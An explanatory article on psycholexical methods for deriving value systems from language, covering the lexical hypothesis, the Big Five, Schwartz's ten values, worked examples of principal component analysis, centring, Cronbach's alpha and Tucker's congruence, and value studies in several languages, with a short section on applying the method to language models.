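# Psycholexical approaches to deriving value systems from language

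## What does it mean to derive values from words?

The psycholexical approach is a method for finding the few basic dimensions behind a large set of human characteristics. Researchers collect the words a language has for those characteristics, have people rate themselves or others on each word, and look for groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. Psychologists developed the method for personality traits during the twentieth century and later applied it to values, the broad goals and principles people use to judge what matters. Since 2024, researchers have also applied it to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

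A list of what people value can start from a theory or from a dictionary. A theorist starts with an account of what human life requires, names the values that should follow from it, and then checks whether questionnaire answers fit the list. The best-known list of this kind, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten values. A lexical researcher collects the dictionary's words for things a person might value and uses people's ratings of those words to group them. She does not need to know beforehand how many basic values there are or what to call them.

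Both theory and the dictionary are open to suspicion as starting points. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that a theory-driven list depends on the theorist's judgement, has limited coverage and adapts poorly to new settings. Schwartz, in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, largely dismisses the problems that lexical researchers have raised. The dictionary looks more neutral, and Saucier and Goldberg (2001), in *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, give a good reason for preferring it. A language has a limited number of single words for what people are like, whereas a psychologist can write a practically endless number of questionnaire items, so nobody can show that a given set of items is a fair sample.

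Starting from a dictionary reduces the theorist's influence but does not remove it, because no volunteer will rate eighteen thousand words and researchers must choose which to keep. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, describe how teams of one or two researchers have usually cut the list by hand, removing words that seemed ambiguous, unfamiliar or redundant. They also point to evidence that these decisions change the final structure.

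### The lexical hypothesis

The method rests on a claim about how languages acquire words. In *Language and Personality* (1976), Lewis Goldberg proposed that the more a difference between people matters, the more they notice it and want to talk about it, and eventually someone invents a word for it. Saucier and Goldberg later gave a fuller account, and the two accounts together amount to three premises.

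1. People notice and talk about the differences that matter in their dealings with one another.
2. What people talk about often tends to get a single word, and frequent use keeps that word alive.
3. The more a difference matters, the more words a language has for it, and the more languages have a word for it.

The last premise affects the results more than it seems to, because the method treats density of vocabulary as a sign of importance. If a language has a dozen near-synonyms for being sociable, people who rate themselves high on one will rate themselves high on the others, and the statistical analysis will identify the cluster as a factor, a dimension that summarises words whose scores move together. A characteristic with only one word can hardly produce a factor. If a language has many words for a characteristic because of something other than its importance, the method will overrate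 that characteristic, and the ratings will not reveal the error.

Saucier and Goldberg restrict the hypothesis to characteristics that people can observe in each other, which makes it a basis for describing people but not necessarily for explaining them. They consider everyday concepts necessary but not sufficient for a science of personality. Raymond Cattell, one of the first psychologists to analyse trait words statistically, described another limit in a 1943 passage that Goldberg quotes. If chairs could talk, Cattell wrote, there would be words for light and heavy sitters. Human vocabularies describe behaviour as it looks to other humans, and they have few words for characteristics that make no difference to anyone else.

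### From eighteen thousand words to five traits

The polymath Francis Galton probably made the first test of the idea. *Francis Galton* (Revelle, 2014) recounts that he searched Roget's Thesaurus in 1884 and found at least 1,000 words for character that differed slightly in meaning. Galton also saw that the words share much of their meaning, and researchers need that overlap to group them.

Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert did the counting properly in 1936. They went through Webster's unabridged dictionary and kept every term that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's, so "walking" was out and "mincing" was in. This left 17,953 terms, which they sorted into four columns:

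- 4,504 names for stable traits, such as "aggressive" and "sociable"
- 4,541 words for passing states, such as "abashed"
- 5,226 judgements of character, such as "worthy"
- 3,682 leftovers, including physical qualities and talents

The borders between the columns were soft. Independent judges who tried the sorting agreed with one another only about 47 percent of the time.

In the 1940s, for lack of resources, Cattell reduced the trait words to 171 terms and then to about 35 composite scales, from which Cattell claimed at least a dozen factors. Goldberg recounts in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993) that when other psychologists analysed Cattell's variables, they reliably found only five factors. Warren Norman suspected that Cattell's early reduction had hidden further dimensions, so Norman returned to the dictionary, extended the list to 18,125 terms and selected some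 2,800 that named stable traits. Later studies using much larger sets of words than Cattell's, including Goldberg's own, again found five factors.

These are the Big Five. Extraversion runs from talkative to silent, agreeableness from kind to hostile, conscientiousness from thorough to careless, and emotional stability from calm to nervous and moody. The fifth factor covers imagination and curiosity, and psychologists have argued over whether to call it intellect or openness to experience. Several of the researchers who ended up with five factors had set out to show something else. John Digman believed in ten, and Goldberg preferred three for some years. This makes their findings better evidence for five factors than confirmations from researchers who already believed in five would have been.

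The evidence is mostly about English, however. Saucier and Goldberg compared studies in English and twelve other languages, each of which had started from its own dictionary, and found that the Big Five appeared most clearly in English and German. Across the languages, sociability, warmth, orderliness and anxiety formed separate factors once researchers extracted enough of them, but the imagination factor had no core that all the languages shared. Even in its most successful application, then, the method has produced a structure that is partly shared by people in general and partly specific to speakers of particular languages.

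### Traits and values

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats Schwartz's earlier definition of a value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in the life of a person or group. Someone can be very untidy and still think order very important. According to *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023), one way to tell traits and values apart is that people may cite a trait to explain what they did ("I'm impatient"), but they cite a value to justify it, because they take values to be reasons.

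Personality traits and values are related to some extent. People high in openness, one of the Big Five traits, also tend to place a high value on self-direction, Schwartz's name for independence. When Schwartz and colleagues separated independence of thought from independence of action in one dataset, only independence of thought accounted for the link.

Psychologists have since extended the lexical method from traits to values and social attitudes. The success of the Big Five does not justify this extension, because the original hypothesis concerns differences between people. The language has a word like "stingy" because some people are stingy and others are not, and it helps to know which is which. But "honesty" and "freedom" name things that nearly everyone wants at least somewhat. Steinert reports a suggestion by the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson that values resemble truisms,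 in that people rarely question them. If so, a language may have a word for a value because its speakers agree about it rather than because they differ.

Applying the lexical hypothesis to values requires replacing its first premise with the claim that people talk about what they want and what they think is right, and that the words they use show what those things are. This seems plausible to me and to lexical researchers, but only in the sense that much of ordinary talk is justification.

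People often use value words to explain to one another why they acted as they did. Unlike a trait rating, which records whether a word fits a person, a value rating records how much weight the person gives to something that hardly anyone rejects.

Traits show in behaviour, so friends and colleagues can rate them, but an observer has to infer a person's values from what the person does and prefers. Trait words are also mostly adjectives, while many value words are nouns, such as "freedom" or "wealth". Researchers therefore cannot reuse Allport and Odbert's list and need a new list of value words, called a value lexicon, for each language.

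### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz's list is the standard against which researchers compare any value system derived from a dictionary. It is based on three things every human group must cope with: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. Each of the ten values relates to one or more of these. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction.

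| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
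| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

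The theory's main claim is that values are arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so an action that serves one tends to serve the other. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person who seeks risk and novelty will have trouble keeping everything safe and settled. Among the four higher-order groups, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence.

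This makes the theory testable. If one value becomes more important to people, neighbouring values should too, and opposing values should become less important. Steinert reports that after the September 11 attacks, Finnish students briefly placed more importance on security and less on openness to change. Schwartz's *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) drew on 97 samples from 44 countries to examine the general structure.

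The number of values, ten, matters much less. Schwartz regarded the circle as a continuum and acknowledged in 1992 that the theory's boundaries between values are arbitrary. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower values and tested these on 6,059 people in ten countries. The finer division can be useful. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict this view. The original list treats both as one value. A lexical system with five or eight factors therefore does not refute Schwartz simply because the number differs. It would challenge the theory if it contained something that the circle has no place for, or arranged the same contents differently.

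### Why the question arises for AI

A language model is a program that calculates which words, or pieces of words, are likely to come next in a text. It writes by choosing a likely continuation, adding it to the text and calculating again. Developers train such models on enormous collections of writing, such as the Pile, which combines 22 data sets. According to Cutler and Condon, these include web pages, books, medical research and YouTube captions.

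A model that has had only this training is a pretrained model. It continues whatever text it receives, in whatever voice that text suggests. Given the question "What matters most to you?", it may answer as a monk or a teenager would, or it may add another question, as if continuing a survey. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train it further on examples of requests with good replies, and often on judgements about which of two replies is better. The resulting model answers as an assistant, in a fairly consistent way. The values in its answers come partly from the original text and partly from what the developers rewarded, so a finding about one type of model may not hold for the other. Ye and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, reasoning that these matter more for public use.

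According to Ye and colleagues, most earlier research on the values of language models relied on Schwartz's list, which psychologists built and validated for humans. It is not obvious that the list fits models. One of its three foundations is the needs of biological organisms, and Schwartz's questionnaires ask about staying healthy and avoiding sickness. A model can answer such questions, but it is hard to say what its answers measure. But models learn from text by people who do fall ill, and they may have learned the human pattern of values along with the language. If so, Schwartz's list would suit them well enough.

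A questionnaire built on the list measures only the values its designers put in, so it cannot show whether models have some priority that humans lack or divide up the familiar values differently. Ye and colleagues therefore used the lexical approach and drew their value words from text that models had written, although it remains uncertain whether a hypothesis about human communities and their vocabularies holds for such systems.

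## How does a list of value words become a small set of factors?

Ye and colleagues took a procedure that psychologists had developed on people and adapted it for language models. *Factors of Values in the Dutch Language and Their Relationship to Factors of Personality* (2008), by the psychologists Boele de Raad and Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven, is a good example to follow from start to finish because it began with several thousand words and later researchers copied much of its procedure. De Raad and Van Oudenhoven chose the words, had people rate them, and reduced the ratings to eight factors. Only the last step is mostly calculation, and it still required them to make choices.

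### Choosing the words

De Raad and Van Oudenhoven picked out 4,659 Dutch words that had something to do with values, then cut the list in stages to 641. For this selection, they defined a value as any fairly lasting characteristic of a person that reflects what is important to them and guides their behaviour and decisions.

Eggimann Zanetti, Ruch and Annen (2023), in *The utility of the psycholexical approach for identifying military core values*, used this definition and the Dutch scoring method to study the Swiss army. They took 90 expressions from about 350 pages of army regulations and ethics documents. Eleven psychologists scored each expression from 1 (clearly not a value) to 4 (very clearly a value), and the researchers kept those with a total score of at least 33, an average of 3 ("probably a value"). The researchers also added ten decoys, such as shoe size and marital status, all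 of which the psychologists rejected.

The decoys show that the judges were paying attention, but items like shoe size were too obvious to cause disagreement. The average total was 29, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so many expressions probably scored near the cut-off. A slightly lower cut-off would have added more words to the list, which is short at 25.

Some of the words that are hard to classify are virtues. *A psycholexical Study of Virtues in the Dutch Language* assumes that virtues are a kind of trait and takes its 153 words from a list of trait terms. The 400 participants rated how well each word described themselves or someone else. "Honesty" could appear on that list or on a list of values, so whether it works as a virtue or a value depends mostly on the question participants are asked.

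Researchers must also decide which parts of speech to include. Lexical studies of values usually prefer nouns, on the grounds that people tend to think of values as nouns. Some evidence from trait research suggests that a broader selection matters. De Raad and Barelds (2008), in *A New Taxonomy of Dutch Personality Traits*, used 2,365 items, including nouns, verbs and longer expressions as well as adjectives. *The role of word-categories in trait-taxonomy* describes the resulting eight factors as versions of the Big Five plus Virtue, Competence and Hedonism. The last three sound a lot like values. This does not prove that the extra word classes produced them, but researchers who used only the usual trait adjectives might have missed them.

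Researchers can also shorten the list by merging synonyms. A Finnish health survey, *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors*, asked people to name their values in their own words, and one author merged similar answers by hand. "Buddies", "good friends" and "friendship" became "friends", while "husband", "wife", "boyfriend" and "girlfriend" became "partner". These and similar mergers reduced 723 terms to 472. Such choices mattered little in this survey because it was not looking for factors, but they can matter a lot in a factor study. If a researcher merges every word for marriage and home life into "family", no family factor can appear, however much people differ in how they value family.

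De Raad and Van Oudenhoven's list of 641 words included 70 synonyms of items in Schwartz's questionnaire, but 25 of Schwartz's items had no direct synonym on the list. They added these 25 for comparison, so participants rated 666 words. The eight factors come from the original 641 alone.

### Collecting the ratings

The 634 participants rated either themselves or another person, indicating for each word how far the value was a guiding principle in that person's life. The ratings form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each word.

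The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no such relation, and -1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. 641 words make 205,120 pairs, far too many to sort by eye.

Correlations depend only on differences between respondents. If every participant gave honesty the top rating, honesty would not correlate with any other value and could not contribute to any factor. The factors therefore describe how people's priorities differ, and they can leave out a value that everybody considers extremely important. This is a drawback in a method meant to find out what a community cares about, but researchers can partly make up for it by also reporting average ratings.

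### Principal component analysis with four words

Principal component analysis replaces a large number of columns with a few new ones that keep as much of the variation as possible. Suppose that people have rated only four words, and that the correlations are these:

| | Honesty | Kindness | Wealth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kindness | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
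| Wealth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Status | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

One can see the two groups at once, which makes it easy to check what the analysis does. To begin with, one rescales each word's ratings to have a variance of 1, so that the four words have a total variance of 4. One then looks for the weighted sum of the words with the largest possible variance, on the condition that the squared weights add up to 1. Here the answer is to give every word a weight of one half. The variance of this sum is its eigenvalue:

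1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8

The next component must be uncorrelated with this one and have the largest variance that remains. It adds honesty and kindness and subtracts wealth and status:

1 + 0.6 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 1.4

The remaining variance lies in the difference between honesty and kindness and the difference between wealth and status, which have an eigenvalue of 0.4 each. The four eigenvalues must add up to 4. The two large ones add up to 3.2, so two factors account for 80 percent of the variance.

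A word's loading is its correlation with a factor, calculated by multiplying the word's weight by the square root of the eigenvalue. On the component that adds up all four words, each word loads 0.67. On the component that contrasts the pairs, honesty and kindness load 0.59 and wealth and status load -0.59. These loadings are correct but unhelpful, because with them we would describe a person as caring a lot about values in general and leaning towards the moral ones. It would be simpler to give one score for moral values and another for material ones.

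Each word can be plotted as a point, with its two loadings as coordinates. Rotation turns the axes until they pass close to the groups of points. The usual method, varimax, keeps the axes at right angles and looks for the position in which each factor has some very high loadings and many close to zero. In this example, the axes turn 45 degrees, and the new loadings for honesty are (0.67 + 0.59)/√2 = 0.89 and (0.67 - 0.59)/√2 = 0.06.

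| Word | All four words (unrotated) | Contrast (unrotated) | Moral values (rotated) | Material values (rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Kindness | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Wealth | 0.67 | -0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Status | 0.67 | -0.59 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Together, the two factors still explain 80 percent of the variance, now 40 percent each. Rotation makes the results easier to interpret without adding information about the respondents. Any other angle would fit the data equally well, so this one is chosen for convenience.

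Strictly speaking, these are components, not factors. Factor analysis in the narrow sense models only the variance that words share. Principal component analysis also includes the variance specific to each word, including the effects of careless answers, so its loadings are higher. For the same four words, factor analysis would give loadings of about 0.77, compared with 0.89 from principal component analysis. Neither technique needs a hypothesis about which words belong together, unlike confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a grouping the researcher has specified in advance.

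### The Dutch factors

The arithmetic is the same for 641 words, but it requires a computer. The eight Dutch factors included Benevolence, Love and happiness, Organization and achievement, Competence, Status and comfort, Spirituality, and Family and tradition.

The participants also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, and most of the links between traits and values make sense. Extraverts tended to value love and happiness. So did agreeable people, who also placed more weight on benevolence and less on status and comfort. Conscientious people tended to value organization and achievement. The questionnaire measures the disputed fifth trait as intellectual autonomy, the habit of forming one's own opinions, and people high in it tended to value competence. Emotional stability was moderately linked to spirituality, which is harder to explain. Studies that use Schwartz's questionnaire typically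 find no significant link between emotional stability and any value.

The factors correspond less neatly to Schwartz's values. Benevolence, Love and happiness, Organization and achievement, and Competence were each related to several factors in Schwartz's list or in earlier lexical studies. Even "benevolence", which appears on both lists, does not mean exactly the same thing in each.

### People who rate everything high

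In the four-word example, all the words loaded equally on the component with the largest eigenvalue. Real data show the same pattern. When Spanish researchers followed the Dutch procedure with 566 words, a general factor of this kind accounted for 17 percent of the variance before rotation. Such a factor arises because some people give higher ratings than others, whatever the word.

This may be a habit. The Spanish participants took about an hour to rate the words and complete a 100-item personality questionnaire, a little over five seconds per item. At that speed, a person may well settle into circling fours. But some people may really care about more things.

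Researchers can remove the general tendency by centring, or ipsatizing, the ratings, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, notes that researchers routinely do this with measures of values but have rarely discussed its consequences. The argument for centring is that values have an order of priority, so it matters less that someone gave honesty a 4 than that the same person gave wealth a 5.

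Centring the ratings in the four-word example lowers the correlation between honesty and kindness from 0.6 to 0.27, and the correlation between honesty and wealth from 0.1 to -0.64. A single factor then accounts for 64 percent of the variance, with honesty and kindness at one end and wealth and status at the other. Before centring, people who cared more about honesty also cared very slightly more about wealth. Afterwards the two look like opposites, even though the answers haven't changed. Both results are true, because the raw ratings show how much people value each thing, while the centred ratings show how much they value it relative to the rest. The effect would be weaker with eight groups of words, because centring would compare each group with the average of many others.

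Schwartz's theory is about which values oppose each other. To draw a circle like his, De Raad and Van Oudenhoven standardised each participant's ratings, which centres them and evens out their spread, and extracted two factors. One separated values such as helpfulness from values such as leadership, much like Schwartz's opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. The other separated order and duty from happiness and joy, where Schwartz has conservation against openness to change. Centring tends to produce opposites, so it is not very surprising that they appeared. The specific oppositions are better evidence, and the second differs from Schwartz's.

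Asking people to rank values would have a similar effect to centring. Eggimann Zanetti and colleagues used ratings, and they acknowledge that this lets respondents call everything important, especially in an army that rewards them for having the right values. They suggest that future studies also use rankings. Ranking stops respondents from rating every value highly, but it cannot show whether someone cares strongly about all the values or hardly at all.

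### How many factors, and what to call them

The eigenvalues in the four-word example leave no doubt that there are two factors. Real eigenvalues usually decline more gradually. For the 25 Swiss army values, the first was 6.81 and the second 2.28. The next four fell slowly from 1.61 to 1.04, and the seventh was just below 1. There are several ways to decide where to stop:

- A common rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a factor ought to carry more variance than a single word. This would give six.
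- In a scree test, the researcher plots the eigenvalues and looks for the point where the curve flattens out. Eggimann Zanetti and colleagues found no clear point.
- In parallel analysis, the researcher generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. This gave five.

The researchers also examined a six-factor solution, but they kept five factors because the sixth had only a few words with sizable loadings and some words loaded on two or three factors at once. A statistical test and their own reading of the words led to the same number, which is reassuring.

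Choosing the number of factors is harder with long lists. In the Spanish study the tenth eigenvalue was still 6.3, so the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 would have been useless. The researchers thought any number from five to ten was statistically defensible, but solutions with more than seven included factors they could not interpret. The five- and seven-factor solutions were about equally stable when they split the word list in half and compared the results, and they chose seven because it added values.

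The number of factors in the Dutch ratings also depends on the level of detail chosen. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* (2011) covers solutions with one to eight factors, based on ratings from the same 634 participants and on German ratings, and arrives at a joint structure of five. This is compatible with the earlier result because the eight factors describe the Dutch vocabulary in more detail, while the five are what Dutch and German have in common, judging by 168 shared words.

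Researchers can avoid choosing a single number of factors by extracting one factor, then two, then three, and tracing how each divides, as Goldberg proposed in 2006. In the Swiss data, a broad factor of military dedication remained intact until the fifth step, when it split into good soldiership (performing one's duty, setting an example) and military conformity (hierarchy, obedience). A reader who wants a coarse description can use the factors from before the split.

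Near-synonyms inflate a factor's eigenvalue. If k words correlate 0.6 with one another and not at all with the rest, their factor has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.6(k - 1). Two such words give 1.6 and five give 3.4.

Finally, researchers have to name the factors, with only the loadings to guide them. Eggimann Zanetti and colleagues gave the name "freedom" to a factor on which peace loads 0.69, freedom and multiculturalism 0.65, autonomy 0.59 and justice 0.57. "Peace" would have been at least as accurate. Security loaded 0.32 on this factor and 0.33 on one they named "mutual respect", and they assigned it to freedom because it seemed closer in meaning. They then aligned "freedom" with security in Schwartz's list of values, though a reader who had only the names would probably have matched it with self-direction. It therefore helps to check the words in each factor before deciding whether two studies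 have found the same value.

### Checking a scale with Cronbach's alpha

Once researchers have a factor, they often add up the ratings of its highest-loading words to give each person a score. They then want to know how reliable the score is, that is, how far it depends on what the words have in common and not on the peculiarities of each. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form,

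α = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

where k is the number of words and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha normally falls between 0 and 1, and many researchers regard 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough. Adding words raises it, even if the words are only loosely related. With an average correlation of just 0.2:

| Number of words | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.91 |

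A long scale can give a dependable score even though no single word in it is a good measure. Over many words, the peculiarities of each tend to cancel out, while whatever the words share adds up.

But a high alpha does not show that the words measure one thing. Suppose a researcher expands the four-word example to twenty moral words and twenty material ones, with the same correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.1 between them. The average correlation among all forty words is about 0.34, and alpha for the whole list is 0.95. The words form two scales that are only weakly related, but someone who saw only the alpha might conclude that they form an excellent scale for a single value.

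## Which value factors have been found in human languages?

Psychologists have given lists of value words to speakers of at least seven languages. Most of the lists yield one factor for kindness towards others and another for status and success. The remaining factors are much less consistent across languages, and the way researchers compare languages can make them look more or less consistent than they are.

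### Estonian, German and Spanish

The earliest of these studies, from 2002, was Estonian. Its researchers picked 560 value words from a dictionary, cut the list to 78, and had 294 people rate them. The ratings gave six factors: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization.

When the researchers factor-analysed these six factors, all six loaded on a single higher-order dimension, so people who rated one group of words highly tended to rate the others highly too. Schwartz's theory would not predict this for hedonism and conservatism, but it would easily arise if some people tended to rate everything highly.

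The Estonian participants also answered Schwartz's questionnaire. Each lexical factor correlated moderately with several of Schwartz's values but closely matched none, and some could hardly be predicted from them. The researchers concluded that Estonian values have a cultural component that the questionnaire doesn't measure. They may be right, but two questionnaires with different wording would correlate imperfectly even if they measured the same thing.

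In Austria, the psychologist Walter Renner used German words to test Milton Rokeach's distinction between terminal values, which are conditions people want to reach, and instrumental values, which are ways of behaving. Renner represented the terminal values with 383 nouns and the instrumental ones with 299 adjectives, and 456 people rated both lists. The nouns gave five factors: Intellectualism, Balance, Conservatism, Salvation and Profit. The adjectives gave four, each corresponding to one of the five, and Renner concluded that people do not make Rokeach's distinction. The lists differed in both type of value and part of speech but gave similar factors, which suggests that the choice between nouns and adjectives does not greatly affect which value factors are found.

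The Spanish study is the best documented of the three. Its researchers began with a database of 31,428 common words and cut it in five stages to 9,762, 2,356, 952, 650 and 566. A single researcher made the first two cuts, which removed more than nine words in ten. The database contained only words of three to twelve letters, on the grounds that most people do not understand or use longer ones. Taken literally, that rule excludes *responsabilidad* and *independencia*, which Spanish speakers commonly know, although shorter related words such as *responsable* could still have been included.

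The raters were 532 undergraduates, about four-fifths of them women and most of them students of psychology or teaching. Their ratings gave seven factors:

- Social recognition covers prestige, power, fame and good looks.
- Competence covers learning, intelligence and efficiency.
- Love and happiness covers affection, friendliness and fun.
- Benevolence covers generosity, compassion and politeness, along with religion.
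- Equilibrium covers calm and good sense.
- Family covers married life, parenthood, a home and a secure job.
- Idealism covers ecology, activism, rebelliousness, altruism and nationalism.

Idealism has the oddest mixture of words. The researchers connect its nationalist words with Spain's strong regional identities, which would make it a local factor. It could also describe politically active students. "Originality" loaded negatively on Family, so students who cared most about settling down cared somewhat less about being original.

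These seven factors accounted for only 34.5 percent of the variance in the ratings. The remaining differences between students' answers were specific to single words or smaller groups of words, or came from careless answers.

### Northern Sotho, Chinese and English

In *The structure of values among Northern Sotho speaking people in South Africa*, Renner, Peltzer and Phaswana (2003) applied the method to 138 nouns and again found five factors. Religion and commitment to other people had a larger place than in German, and the two went together. The remaining factors partly resembled the German ones, but Renner and colleagues thought they mainly reflected the religious and collective values of traditional African culture.

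A 2023 Chinese study drew its value words from a survey, a political text and earlier research instead of a dictionary. The researchers first asked 952 people what was most important to them personally. They then read all four volumes of *Xi Jinping: The Governance of China* and extracted the values promoted there. After adding words from earlier research, they cut the list to 76 and asked 1,814 people to choose the five they valued most.

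The change of method had a large effect on the rankings. Patriotism was tenth among the answers people gave unprompted and second among the words they chose from the list, while friendship fell from fifth to 45th. The two surveys had different participants, and the list included more words that could rank above friendship, but such a large drop suggests that people do not simply report fixed priorities. The researchers think that an open question makes people think of personal concerns, while a list reminds them of values society promotes. Some people may also have chosen patriotism because it seemed the proper answer.

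The researchers grouped values by which words the same people had chosen, and found four clusters: self-fulfilment, self-cultivation, interpersonal ethics and social development. They included only the 33 most popular words, so "belief" (36th) and "power" (38th) could not contribute to a cluster, even if people differed sharply over them.

*Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals* (Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues, 2019) examines English words for goals, which are close to values but also include things people want to avoid. The researchers found 1,060 such words, and 1,026 people rated how committed they were to approaching or avoiding each goal. The ratings gave four components: Prominence, Inclusiveness, Negativity prevention and Tradition. A shortened questionnaire showed the same four-part structure in five further studies with 1,396 people, which is more replication than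 most of the value studies have had.

The table lists the studies with the Dutch one for comparison.

| Language | Words and raters | Factors or clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian (2002) | 78 words, 294 people | Benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism, self-realization |
| German, in Austria (2003) | 383 nouns and 299 adjectives, 456 people | Intellectualism, Balance, Conservatism, Salvation, Profit |
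| Northern Sotho (2003) | 138 nouns | Five, with religion and social commitment prominent |
| Dutch (2008) | 641 words, 634 people | Eight, including Benevolence, Love and happiness, Competence, Status and comfort, Spirituality |
| Spanish (2012) | 566 words, 532 people | Social recognition, Competence, Love and happiness, Benevolence, Equilibrium, Family, Idealism |
| English (2019) | 1,060 words for goals, 1,026 people | Prominence, Inclusiveness, Negativity prevention, Tradition |
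| Chinese (2023) | 76 words, 1,814 people | Self-fulfilment, self-cultivation, interpersonal ethics, social development |

In *Taxonomy and structure of the Romanian personality lexicon*, Burtăverde and De Raad (2019) had 515 people describe themselves with 412 trait adjectives, and a five-factor solution reflected the Big Five. Research on values has no equivalent standard set of factors that a study of a new language could confirm or contradict.

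### How to compare two languages

To find out whether two languages share a factor, researchers translate both lists, keep the words that have an equivalent in each language, and check whether the same words load on the same factors.

Since every rotation fits the data equally well, two teams could publish different-looking factors from identical data. Before comparing two languages, researchers therefore rotate one language's factors until their loadings match the other's as closely as possible. With few words and many factors, this procedure, called target rotation, can make even unrelated data look similar.

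The usual measure of agreement is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the loading of word i on a factor in one language, and yᵢ is the loading of its translation on the corresponding factor in the other. The coefficient is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a moral factor has these loadings in three invented languages:

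| Word | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Kindness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Wealth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Status | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

For A and B, the products of the loadings add up to 0.48 + 0.49 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.99. The squared loadings add up to 1.14 in A and 0.90 in B, so

φ = 0.99 / √(1.14 × 0.90) = 0.98

By a common rule of thumb, a result of 0.95 or more means that two factors are practically the same, and 0.85 to 0.94 means that they are fairly similar. The result for languages A and C is 0.64, which is below both ranges. In language C, honesty goes with status instead of kindness, as it might in a place where people think of honesty mainly as a matter of reputation.

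The coefficient can overstate how similar two factors are. Unlike a correlation, it does not subtract the average loading, so it is positive for any two factors on which every word loads positively, whatever the pattern of loadings. For example, if four words load 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in one language and 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in another, their order is reversed and the correlation between the loadings is -1, but the congruence is 0.88. This matters for values because people who rate everything high produce a general factor of this kind.

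It also helps to know how well a factor agrees with itself. When the Spanish researchers compared random halves of their word list, the seven factors had the congruences below. (The halves had no words in common, so presumably they compared the participants' scores on the factors instead of the loadings.)

| Spanish factor | Congruence between halves |
|---|---|
| Social recognition | 0.95 |
| Competence | 0.92 |
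| Benevolence | 0.85 |
| Love and happiness | 0.85 |
| Equilibrium | 0.74 |
| Family | 0.70 |
| Idealism | 0.67 |

Three of the seven factors fall short of fair similarity even within Spanish. If they failed to appear in Dutch or German, that might be because the cultures differ or because the factors were never very stable in Spanish.

### The factors that recur

*German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* followed the steps above with a German list of 496 words and the Dutch list, and calculated congruences before and after target rotation. Three different procedures produced the same five joint factors, so the factors do not depend on one way of matching the languages.

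In 2016 De Raad, Renner and colleagues added the Spanish data and described a common structure with five components: Interpersonal Relatedness, Status and Respect, Commitment and Tradition, Competence, and Autonomy. Competence was already a separate factor in Dutch and Spanish. Status and Respect resembles Dutch Status and comfort, Spanish Social recognition and Austrian Profit. Autonomy is more surprising, since neither the Austrian nor the Spanish study had named a factor for it.

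The Spanish researchers had earlier made a different comparison using only their own data. They searched their own list for equivalents of the words that define the factors in other studies, and found 116 for the Dutch system, 43 for the Estonian, 47 for the Austrian and 88 for Schwartz's. They could then score each Spanish student on all five systems. Together, the seven Spanish factors predicted every factor in the other systems well, with multiple correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. The other systems predicted the Spanish factors less consistently. The Estonian and Austrian factors did not predict Equilibrium and Family very well, and Schwartz's values did not predict Equilibrium very well either.

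These figures probably overstate the agreement. Students' scores on the "Dutch" and Spanish factors came partly from the same ratings of the same words, so some correlation was inevitable. The researchers also chose the seven factors partly for their resemblance to those in previous studies, so not all of that resemblance can count as a discovery.

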